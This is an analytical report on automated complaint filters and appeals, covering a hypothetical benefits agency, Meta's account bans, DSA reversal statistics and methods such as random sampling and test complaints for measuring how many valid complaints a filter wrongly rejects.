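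Software has also changed since 2019. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that a system needs feedback or more training before it can revise what it has learned. A language model can consider the details of a letter before it answers, and a developer can instruct it to look for facts that do not fit the category or to ask for missing information. In the sellers' appeals trial, the system did much better once it could ask. It is not yet clear whether this would be enough for a wholly new kind of complaint.

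Even a model that interpreted Joan's letter correctly would not necessarily apply the lesson to her neighbour's unless somebody gave it the earlier case or changed its instructions. A clerk who had rung the council about Joan would know what to do with the neighbour's letter the same afternoon, although a clerk at the next desk might not.

Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that an appeal should perhaps go to people, or a model, not involved in the original decision. They also suggest showing people anonymized cases similar to their own, so that they can explain why theirs is different. If the agency showed Joan three cases that its software considered similar to hers, she might see at once that all three people had moved to another building.

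Combining officials with software does not guarantee the strengths of both. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports on two years of observation at an agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms. Faults in the algorithms led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions, and caseworkers had to do extra work to make up for those faults. The agency's decisions therefore still depended on how each caseworker coped with the software.

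### Whether a person after the filter corrects it

Many rules on automated decisions rely on a person who can overrule the software. In a complaints office, this safeguard depends on which complaints that person reads. In the earlier example, the filter with a blind spot rejected 5,800 complaints, 1,000 of them valid. An officer who reads only what the filter passes on would never see those 1,000 valid complaints.

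The agency could have an officer check every rejection before it became final. At two minutes each, that would take about 193 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The officer would also have little reason to disagree with the filter. Since 4,800 of the 5,800 rejections are right, an officer who approved them all without reading any would be correct 83% of the time. Each disagreement would take time to investigate, and the officer might have to explain it to a manager.

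Officials deferred to other people's judgments long before they had computers. Lipsky lists "rubber-stamping" among the ways they save effort, and describes receptionists and clerks whose informal judgments shape what their superiors see. The Dutch grants officials deferred to a computer's proposals in the same way, even though they had full legal responsibility. This suggests that making someone formally accountable does not ensure that they think about the case.

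Australian courts have looked for evidence that a decision-maker really considered a case. According to Miller, judges have overturned immigration decisions because the person deciding had too little time even to read the material. He advises agencies to ask whether the official has enough time, can see the original evidence and has the authority to reject the software's answer, and whether officials ever do. An agency could check much of this from its own records. For example, if an officer had approved 400 rejections in an hour, the agency could conclude from that alone that the review had failed.

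Reviewers are more useful when they answer a different question from the software. Amsterdam's parking cameras read number plates and check whether the driver has paid. Before the city issues a fine, an inspector looks at four photographs to check whether the camera misread the plate or the driver had an innocent reason for not paying, such as unloading at the kerb. If the photographs leave any doubt, the inspector can send a colleague on a scooter to look. One weakness is that the inspector works for the company that runs the system, but the photographs may show facts that are not in the payment register. In Joan's case, an officer who had only the benefits agency's address record would have no such advantage.

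How software presents its answer also matters. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts, people coped better with the AI's mistakes when they saw arguments on both sides. A filter could give an officer the best reasons for and against rejecting a complaint. However, the experiment involved members of the public working on single posts, not officials with a queue.

Some reviewers make matters worse when they disagree with software. On England's NHS 111 telephone line, clinicians missed more of the callers who soon needed hospital care than the software script did, although they also raised fewer false alarms. An agency therefore can't assume that officers are always right when they overrule its filter.

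None of this research measures how often officers who check a filter's rejections catch valid complaints. An agency could measure this by secretly adding complaints it had already upheld to the rejections and counting how many the officer caught.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A fair comparison would give people and a filter the same complaints and have an independent reviewer with the full files decide which were valid. None of these studies did that, so they cannot show whether people or a filter would miss fewer valid complaints. They show that people and software both make errors, but that those errors tend to follow different patterns.

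Suppose 600 people in renumbered flats complain, and ten clerks share the letters equally. Five clerks assume that a new address means a move and reject every letter they get. The other five ring the council and uphold every complaint they get. A filter that mistakes renumbering for a move rejects all 600. If people ask for a second look, letters rejected by a clerk go to one of the ten clerks at random, while letters rejected by the filter go back to the same filter.

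| Valid complaints rejected | Ten clerks | Filter with the error | Filter after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first look | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| If everyone rejected asks again | 150 | 600 | 0 |
| If one in five of those rejected asks again | 270 | 600 | 0 |

The clerks' disagreement is unfair, because two neighbours with the same problem can get different answers. But it gives people who ask again a chance of success, and the agency can see from the 300 complaints the clerks uphold at first that something is wrong with its address data. Neighbours who compare their letters might notice too. The faulty filter gives everyone the same refusal, which can look like settled policy.

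The protection is weaker if few people ask again, as the last row shows. It disappears if the clerks all make the same mistake, because a second clerk would then repeat the first one's error. This could easily happen if their manager had told them that every new address counts as a move.

The filter's advantage is that the agency can test it more easily. Staff could write a hundred invented letters about renumbered flats, run them through the filter before it went into use, and repeat the test after every change. Testing ten clerks would take up their working time, and they might be more careful than usual if they knew about the test. However, someone would first have to think of renumbering as a possible problem.

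In principle, one correction to the filter protects all 600 people, while a manager has to change the habits of five clerks. But Miller warns that correcting software can be slow and expensive, especially if it belongs to an outside supplier. Amsterdam's civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that the city's contracts typically last three years, and that new requirements for suppliers' technology sometimes have to wait for the next contract. They also said that when a new city government changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that applies it.

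A manager could send the five clerks a one-line email explaining that renumbering is not a move. If the agency controls its filter's written instructions, it could add the same line just as quickly and test the result that day. If the agency has to wait for a new contract to change the filter, the clerks may be handling the complaints correctly years before the filter does.

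## What the record of platform appeals shows

Online platforms have left a large record of real appeals. Users often say that software banned them and then rejected their appeals. EU law also requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

### Meta's bans and appeals since 2025

In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, according to a Slashdot summary of BBC reporting. But Meta often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them.

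In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation firms (Meta, 2026). It also launched an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, which typically replies in under five seconds. The assistant can explain to users why Meta removed a post, what their appeal options are and what happens next. Meta said that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were positive, but people who gave up on it may not have left feedback.

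In the same announcement, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. On its transparency site, Meta says that people make the final decision on these appeals. The promise in the announcement would hold even if people only trained the software and checked a sample of its work, whereas the statement on the site requires a person to act on every appeal, even if only to approve the software's recommendation. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta did not answer when a journalist asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals. The Next Web reports that some months after the announcement, Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who had judged accounts and appeals.

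Many users say they never reached anyone who could help. Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, and its accounts had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged them for deletion in March 2026. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In Toronto, Jasmine Ault said she had reached only chatbots in the days after Meta deleted her accounts in September, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026).

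Two of the people Ströbele Romero interviewed describe appeals that hardly seemed to work. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, followed a link to object to his ban and saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Ann Austin, who founded an arts platform run from Hamburg, paid for Meta's subscriptions just to get human support. She spoke once to a person, who could not help.

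Meta uses automated enforcement, plans to use more of it, and has wrongly banned some people, but how often it does so has not been established. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026. Such a collection can't show what share of Meta's bans are wrong.

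The claim that software alone refuses appeals also comes mainly from users' accounts. Many people told the Oversight Board that Meta had refused their appeals within moments, though the Board called these reports anecdotal. If the reports are accurate, nobody can have read those appeals properly. But the Board stopped taking comments on 3 February 2026 (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026), about six weeks before Meta published its statement that people make the final decision, so the comments can't show that Meta has broken that promise.

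The later cases don't show whether a person decided the appeals either. Hanson waited a week for a reply, but an automated reply can also take a week. Ault could reach only chatbots, but a chatbot may answer a user's questions while a person decides the appeal. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long it takes to refuse appeals and how often an employee opens the file before an appeal is refused.

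### What an appeal adds to the first decision

In June 2026, the Oversight Board set out principles for appeals against account bans. It said platforms should let users give written reasons, keep showing them the rule they supposedly broke, and perhaps offer labels such as "it's satire" for posts that may fall under an exception. It said platforms should also tell users what part automation played. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if the same software simply processes the same information again.

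The Board wants platforms to use AI in appeals for more thorough reviews, and to give priority to human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation is enough for a permanent ban. However, somebody or something has to recognise the edge cases. If the software wrongly classifies a family photograph as child abuse material with high confidence, it may not mark the case as doubtful. Sending every appeal against a one-violation ban to a person would avoid this problem, but would take more staff.

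These principles are not binding. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. The Board also listed the figures that platforms should publish about account bans, such as how many accounts they disable under each rule, but the list does not include the number of appeals or how many succeed.

In October 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Their appeal forms did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For example, someone whose Facebook page had disappeared could not attach a document to prove that it was theirs. Meta denied breaking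 the law and said it had already changed its appeal tools.

If the Commission was right, reviewers often had little more information than the first decision-maker. A person might still notice something in a post that the software had missed, but neither a person nor software could learn from the form that a hacker had posted it. Missing evidence mattered a great deal in the trial of sellers' appeals, and the same may be true of appeals against bans, whether a person or software reviews them.

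Meta has agreed to change the forms. The European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box for their explanation and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

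The Commission did not rule that Meta had broken the law, and it told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open a new case, but has none open on Meta's moderation or complaint channels. Martha Dimitratou, the head of Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the attached evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

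A text box helps only if users know what to write in it. In May 2026, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and several LGBTQIA+ organisations demanded that Meta stop blocking accounts without proper reasons. According to Bits of Freedom's *Letter to Meta* (2026), Meta never made clear which content had broken which rule. Meta says it gives the reasons the DSA requires. A user told only that they broke a rule on "account integrity" has little to explain or disprove, like Joan Pryce with her notice about a "change of circumstances".

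### How many decisions platforms reverse

Users can complain to the platform, and Article 21 of the DSA also lets them take a dispute to a certified independent body. In February 2026, the Commission counted about 165 million decisions that users had contested with platforms since the law took full effect two years earlier. Platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

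Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a more detailed count, based on the largest platforms' official filings for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed their original decision in 39.1% of them, though the rate varied greatly between platforms.

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
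| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The combined reversal rate would be 28% if Google Search had reversed none of its decisions and 56% if it had reversed all of them. The Commission's total and Maynard's may also cover different mixes of platforms. The difference between the Commission's 30% and Maynard's 39% therefore doesn't show that platforms now make more mistakes or treat complaints more generously.

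*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the transparency reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the same half-year with a public database of individual moderation decisions, and found problems with the data from all eight. For instance, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, not counting advertisements, but the database contained only about 170,000. It also reported that its automated moderation of user content found just 0.15% of what it should have found, which suggests that YouTube calculated the figure in an unusual way.

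Trujillo and colleagues did not examine complaint outcomes in their main analyses, so those analyses neither confirm nor refute the reversal rates. They do give reason to treat differences of a few percentage points between platforms as uncertain. The gap between TikTok's 46% and YouTube's 10% is much larger, but it could partly reflect different ways of counting complaints.

### Why most out-of-court decisions go against platforms

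Very few users take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. Many of these rulings did not involve a review of the case, so the percentage does not show how often platforms are wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, asks the platform for the post that led to a removal or suspension. If the platform does not supply it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without examining whether the user broke a rule. The centre's *Transparency Report* of May 2026 covers the year to March 2026 and shows how much default decisions affect the total.

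| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By default, for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| After review, for the user | 1,714 | 17% |
| After review, for the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 100% |

Users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The 88% figure is close to the 85.5% in the platforms' filings, which suggests that the filings also count default decisions as losses.

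Reports from a second body, User Rights in Berlin, show a similar pattern. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that 84.4% of User Rights' concluded cases went against the platform, compared with 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. In cases where users challenged a content restriction and the platform was supposed to supply the content, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and users won nearly all of those. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in the system's success.

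The Commission's review gave a much lower figure than the platforms' filings. It reported that out-of-court bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of those they resolved. Appeals Centre Europe alone made over 10,000 decisions in a year, so the Commission's total probably covers a shorter period or leaves out most default decisions.

Even the 59% is a poor estimate of how often platforms wrongly punish users. More than 2,100 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed were about reported posts that a platform had left online, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 63% of these. Three campaign groups had brought over 1,000 of the cases. When users challenged the removal of their own content, the centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions. It overturned 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed, of which there were fewer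 than 150.

The last figure is the most relevant to Meta's bans, but it describes a small and possibly unusual group. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2%. If platforms mostly send content when they expect to win, 35% is too low for the other disputes. If they mostly fail to find it in old or confusing cases, 35% could be too high or too low. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not locate the content, and sometimes sent only the short description on a user's profile.

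Appeals Centre Europe does not accept some of the most serious complaints. It excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, although people who wrote to the Oversight Board complained of wrongful bans in both kinds of case. The Next Web reports that hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. If Meta banned any of those accounts for what the hackers then posted, the owners could not take the dispute to the centre.

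Winning by default may not restore an account, because platforms only have to engage with the out-of-court process in good faith and don't have to follow its decisions. At User Rights, one such dispute body, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, compared with less than 7% for Meta. A default decision can therefore be recorded as a defeat for Meta while the user remains banned.

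### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

Some users also lose the ability to complain, because the DSA lets platforms suspend people who keep submitting "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Maynard found 1,654,304 such suspensions in the filings for the second half of 2025. YouTube issued 1,516,915 of them, or about one for every four complaints it rejected.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. If one person objects to every comment that YouTube removes, reviewers have less time for a creator who has lost her livelihood. YouTube's low reversal rate may mean that many complaints are hopeless, but it could also mean that YouTube's reviewers or software are rejecting valid ones. The suspensions don't show which explanation is right, because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

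The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the DSA's requirement to consider each case individually. YouTube made more than 8,200 of these suspensions a day on average. At five minutes each, assessing them would take nearly 690 hours a day, or about 86 people working eight-hour shifts. YouTube could afford to employ that many people, but the totals do not show whether people did the work. YouTube's data has other oddities, so the figure might not count separate decisions about separate people.

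Suspensions are most dangerous when a filter repeats the same mistake. Suppose Joan's benefits agency had a similar rule. She writes three times about the new door numbers, and the filter mistakes each letter for an unfounded complaint about a move. The agency takes these errors as evidence that Joan abuses the system, so it warns her and then stops processing her complaints. When she finally gets a council letter confirming the renumbering and sends it in, nobody reads it.

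No published figure shows how many valid complaints YouTube has lost in this way. If its suspended users would have made another million complaints, and 1% of them were valid, 10,000 valid complaints would have gone unreviewed. Suspended users can still go to an out-of-court body, but Appeals Centre Europe received fewer than 500 eligible disputes about YouTube in a year.

Suspensions can also make the complaint system look more effective. A platform may exclude complaints it refuses to process from its count of decided complaints. If the suspended users were mostly people whose complaints had failed, the reversal rate would rise even though the platform had corrected no more mistakes.

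An organisation could reduce the harm by keeping suspensions short, lifting them for any new and serious decision, and having a person read at least one earlier complaint before imposing a suspension. It could also exempt complaints that include new evidence. Joan's letter from the council would then reach somebody even if her first three letters had not.

### What high reversal rates prove

Platforms reversed about 17.7 million decisions in half a year, so complaining to a platform clearly can work. Some reversals may have followed a change by the user, such as a seller correcting a product listing, but this is unlikely to explain most of them. The platforms' first decisions must have included millions of mistakes, or at least decisions that the platforms did not want to defend.

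Few people complain, so a platform can reverse a high share of the decisions they complain about even if most of its first decisions were right. According to the filings that Trujillo and colleagues examined, TikTok took about 259 million actions on its own initiative under its rules in the second half of 2025. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or 2.8 per hundred actions. YouTube took about 30 million actions, excluding those against advertisements, and reversed about 670,000 decisions, or 2.2 per hundred. These figures are similar, although the share of complaints that led to a reversal was nearly five times as high at TikTok. YouTube's share was lower mainly because its users complained far more often, about 23 times per hundred actions compared with 6 at TikTok.

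These are rough comparisons. Some complaints come from people who reported other users' posts and disagreed when the platform rejected their reports. Including YouTube's actions against advertisements would lower its figure to 0.9. The calculation also leaves out people who had a valid complaint but did not make it.

At this scale, even accurate software can produce many valid complaints. Facebook reported that 96% of the content its automated systems acted against broke the rules. If that rate had held for all of the roughly 172 million actions it took on its own initiative in that half-year, nearly 7 million would have been mistakes.

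Reversal rates are a poor measure of how well a platform reviews complaints. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints and reverses 390 decisions, all of them correctly. Its review found every valid complaint if there were 390, but only half of them if there were 780. The reversal rate is 39% in both cases. The platform could also raise the rate by making worse first decisions, since more complaints would then be obviously valid.

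The out-of-court cases show that platforms leave some mistakes uncorrected. When Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it disagreed with 52% of the removals that users challenged. But that figure is not a reliable estimate for the tens of millions of complaints that platforms rejected, because there were fewer than 600 of these cases and users chose which ones to bring, perhaps picking unusually strong ones.

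The published rates also don't show whether a person or a program reviewed each complaint. If software made many of the 17.7 million reversals, automated review can at least sometimes correct automated decisions. If people made nearly all of them, the figures are evidence for keeping people in the process. Lawyers disagree about whether the DSA requires a person to look at each complaint, so we can't infer from the law who reviewed them.

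It is hard to tell even which of Meta's original decisions were made by software alone. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their official reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that neither had marked any decision as fully automated in the public database. Researchers therefore could not reliably separate appeals against automated bans from appeals against bans decided by humans.

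## How to find out what a filter has wrongly turned away

Reversal rates cover only the complaints that somebody reviewed, so they reveal little about the ones a filter rejected. At the benefits agency with the renumbered flats, 4,000 of the 10,000 complaints are valid, and the shared blind spot raises the number of valid complaints the filter rejects from 400 to 1,000. Managers there would see little sign of this increase in the usual figures.

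| | No blind spot | Blind spot | Blind spot, more unfounded complaints rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints rejected | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complaints officers review | 4,800 | 4,200 | 3,600 |
| Decisions reversed | 3,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Overturn rate | 75% | 71% | 83% |

The overturn rate falls from 75% to 71%, which a different mix of cases could easily explain. There are 600 fewer reversals, and managers might conclude that first decisions have improved. If the filter also rejects more unfounded complaints, the overturn rate rises to 83%, even though the same 1,000 people have lost their chance of a review.

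### Checking a random sample of rejections

The most direct remedy is to fully investigate a random sample of rejected complaints. If the agency samples 300 of the 5,800 complaints rejected by the filter with the blind spot, about 52 of them, or 17%, should be valid. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, so the agency can estimate that the filter wrongly rejected roughly 750 to 1,250 complaints. Officers upheld 3,000 of the complaints the filter passed, so its sensitivity is between about 71% and 80%, well below the 90% the agency expected. Around 39 of the 52 would come from renumbered flats, so the reviewers would probably find the cause too.

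At an hour each, the 300 reviews would take one person about eight weeks. Reviewing all 5,800 would take about three years.

If none of the 300 sampled complaints were valid, about 1% of all the rejected complaints, or 58 people's, could still be valid. If 30 wrongful rejections shared a cause, the sample would probably include one or two of them, but about one time in five it would include none. The agency can improve its chances of finding such errors by sampling separately from categories where unusual complaints tend to end up, such as "general enquiry".

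Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts documents for a court case, and they call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. But Grossman and Cormack warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that such samples give only a coarse estimate of sensitivity, which here is the share of valid complaints that the filter passes. Suppose the filter rejects 100,000 complaints and officers uphold 1,000 of those it passes. If the agency samples 385 rejections and finds four valid ones, the filter may have wrongly rejected anywhere from about 300 to 2,600 complaints, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 28% to 77%.

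Losses also accumulate over several steps. In Grossman and Cormack's example, three successive steps keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, so only 42% remain at the end. The agency should therefore draw its sample from everything that any step turned away, including letters that a clerk closed as a change of address.

The test also becomes unreliable if the agency repeats it until the filter passes, a problem that *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes for legal searches. Suppose 2% of the complaints a filter rejects are valid, and the agency approves the filter if a sample of 50 rejected complaints contains no valid ones. The filter has a 36% chance of passing the first test. If the agency responds to each failure with an adjustment that doesn't improve the filter, then tests it on a new sample, the chance of passing within three attempts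 is 74%.

American states already check refused unemployment claims in this way. They draw random samples of denials every week, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 01-26*. Each year, investigators examine at least 150 cases per state for each of three types of denial, using new interviews as well as the existing file. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 11% and 13% of denials of each type were wrong in 2023. State agencies had already corrected only 2% to 13% of those mistakes, depending on the type. Normal procedures could not have detected 45% of the wrong denials about past earnings.

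The U.S. Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out mistakes that the agency or an appeal had already corrected, so it roughly measures what the complaint channel missed. Figures for a single state are less precise, because a 12% error rate in 150 cases has a margin of about plus or minus five points. Finding a mistake doesn't guarantee a remedy. In Georgia, more than a quarter of the people wrongly denied could not receive payment. O'Rourke thinks this was probably because of state rules on when decisions become final.

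An agency has to define carefully what counts as a mistake. America's food-aid programme had a national error rate of 43.81% for refused and terminated cases in the year to September 2024, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Federal Fiscal Year (FFY) 24 FoodShare Quality Control Data* (2025). But the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice counts as an error even if the refusal was correct, so the share of people wrongly refused food aid could be much lower.

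### Keeping the filter's verdict from reviewers

A reviewer who knows that the filter rejected a complaint may reject it for that reason. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar influence on people checking AI-generated adverts. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the software's findings were on screen, but in only 19% of the same scenes two weeks later, when the findings were hidden. The software may have helped the reviewer find real defects, and nobody had established the right answers for these adverts. But an agency can't test a filter with judgments that depend so heavily on the filter's own decisions.

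Asking people to look for the software's mistakes only partly helps. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when the AI was wrong. Grossman and Cormack argue that if reviewers know or can guess the earlier verdict, nobody can say how far off the resulting estimate could be.

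Removing the label is not enough if reviewers know that the filter rejected every complaint in the pile. The agency could mix the 300 rejected complaints with 300 that the filter passed on, and remove the labels, scores and summaries from all of them. This need not double the work, because officers have to decide the other 300 anyway.

Reviewers also need evidence from outside the agency. If they checked only the agency's address register, they would find 13 valid complaints instead of 52, and estimate about 250 wrongful rejections instead of 1,000.

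### Test complaints and a way round the filter

The agency can also test its filter on complaints whose correct outcome it already knows. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used this method on AI systems that review scientific papers. For each set of papers, the researchers prepared 45 copies with deliberate errors and 15 clean ones, to count both missed errors and false alarms. The agency likewise needs to test both valid and invalid complaints, because a filter that passed on every complaint would make no mistakes on the valid ones.

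Test complaints should arrive through the public website, telephone line or post, so that they test the chatbot and the form as well as the classifier. Pairs of letters that differ only in whether they mention a solicitor would show whether the filter is more likely to escalate complaints that do. Staff can only test for problems they think of, but an ombudsman could suggest others from cases at different agencies, and keep the letters secret so that the supplier could not adjust the filter to pass the test.

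Letting a random sample of complaints bypass the filter can reveal problems that nobody has thought of. Suppose the agency sends 500 of its 10,000 complaints straight to officers, mixed in with those that the filter passes on, and the officers uphold about 200 of them, or 40%. Of the 9,500 complaints that the filter checks first, officers uphold about 2,850, or 30%. The gap suggests that the filter wrongly turns away about a quarter of valid complaints. Officers would have to review about 290 more complaints than usual, but people in the sample with valid complaints would get their remedy at once.

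A telephone number that anyone can use to reach a person can help some people whose complaints were wrongly turned away, but it can't reliably measure how often that happens, because the callers choose themselves. It could help Joan Pryce if she found the number and had time to wait. If mainly people with advisers knew about the number, the complaints escalated through it would mostly be theirs.

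### Following up people who gave up

These methods mostly miss people who leave before they lodge a complaint. To find them, the agency can take a random sample of the calls and chats that never reached a staff member, phone those people a week later and ask whether they still have a problem.

Suppose 2,000 contacts ended with the chatbot. The agency rings 200 of those people, 120 answer, and 12 turn out to have a valid complaint. If none of the 80 who didn't answer had one, the rate of valid complaints is 6%, or 120 people out of 2,000. If all 80 did, it is 46%, or 920 people. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have lost their home or can't pay their phone bill are among the hardest to reach.

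It may be better to start from the agency's original decisions, as the American unemployment programme does. A random sample of stopped payments includes people who never contacted the agency. Investigators can then ask people whose payments were wrongly stopped whether they tried to complain and what happened. This costs more than ringing chatbot users because every case needs a full investigation.

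### Records that keep the complainant's own words

Nobody can recheck a complaint if the agency has kept only the filter's label. The agency should keep the person's exact words, along with the filter's label, score, threshold, summary and version, and record whether anyone opened the original complaint.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, reproduce it and challenge it. The record must also be true, which is harder to check. Brandes ran automatic checks on 164 deliberately damaged versions of three invented records. A standard format check caught missing fields but accepted a record whose most important fields were empty. A false record passed every check. The entry "change of address" in Joan's file would be complete and correctly formatted but wrong, and only her sentence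 about the numbers on the doors would reveal the error.

Brandes also checked whether the format of the EU's public database of moderation decisions covers ten questions that a good record should answer. The format fully covers four, partly covers two, and has no place for the other four, such as how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 real entries, the platform had not explained in its own words why the post or account broke the rule. These results are preliminary because the test was small and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

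Keeping full complaints creates a privacy risk because they often contain details about illness, debt or violence. An agency could keep every complaint until the deadlines for appeals and complaints to outside bodies have passed, then keep only a random sample with the names removed.

### What existing records can prove

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta propose a check that needs no new sample because it uses the successful appeals that a platform has already recorded. The paper is purely theoretical and has no results from any platform.

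Let D be the number of automated removals in a defined group, R the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and F the unknown number of wrongful removals. Let ε be the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as posts that the platform restored out of goodwill. Then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Every genuine reversal corresponds to a wrongful removal, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as genuine reversals. The platform's error rate is therefore at least (1 − ε)R/D, where D is the number of removals, R is the number of reversals and ε is the share of reversals that were not genuine. If this figure is greater than b, the maximum error rate the platform set itself, the platform has missed its target. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform with a target of 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36%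 of the reversals were not genuine.

The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Every reversal in the count belongs to the same group of decisions.
- No decision counts twice.
- The appeal reviewer had the same evidence as the original system and applied the same rules and standard.
- Apart from the share ε, a reversal means that the original decision was wrong under the platform's own rules.
- The platform set its target for this group before it knew the outcomes.

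A sixth assumption applies only if the platform also uses an audit. The audit's margin of error must be reliable, and its sample must not depend on who appealed.

The number of successful appeals gives a minimum for how many complaints the filter wrongly turned away. This minimum holds even if the people who appeal are not typical, though it will be low if few people appeal.

The assumption about evidence limits the method's use for benefits. If Joan wins because she sends the council's letter, her case does not count, since the software never had it. A shared blind spot can also stop the check from finding a problem. Suppose the 10,000 complaints came from 50,000 stopped payments, the agency had promised that no more than 6.5% of those stops would be wrong, and every reversal rested on the original evidence. Without the blind spot, there would be 3,600 reversals (7.2%), enough to prove that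 the agency had broken its promise. With it, there would be 3,000 (6%), too few for the check to find anything. Agarwal and colleagues accept that finding nothing does not prove good quality, and that an organisation could prevent the check from finding a problem by granting fewer appeals.

They also reject the idea of raising an alarm when reversals exceed an audit's upper estimate of the number of errors. If the audit is sound, that estimate will nearly always be above the true number, which genuine reversals can't exceed. An alarm would therefore usually mean that something was wrong with the audit or the records.

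The same reasoning applies to a complaint filter. If an ombudsman upholds 60 complaints that the filter rejected, and does so on the evidence the filter had, the filter wrongly rejected at least 60. This is true however few people went to the ombudsman.

### What outsiders can check today

The DSA requires the largest platforms to have independent audits. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) found that the first audit reports varied widely in how they described their samples. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items from any group of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for choosing sample sizes but did not name them.

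A sample of 25 rejected complaints would almost certainly include a valid one, since 17% of the complaints the agency rejects are valid. But if auditors found none, the true share could still be as high as 11%, or about 650 people. EY used its samples to check whether items had a required feature, such as being valid, rather than to estimate an error rate, but its reports did not give enough detail about which features it checked.

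Outsiders can also compare a platform's own figures with one another. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported about 18.0 million account terminations in one period, while the EU's public database had 12.6 million. In the next period, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million. The two sources use different terms, so the gaps don't prove that Instagram hid any bans. But an outsider who doesn't know how many decisions there were can't use Agarwal and colleagues' check.

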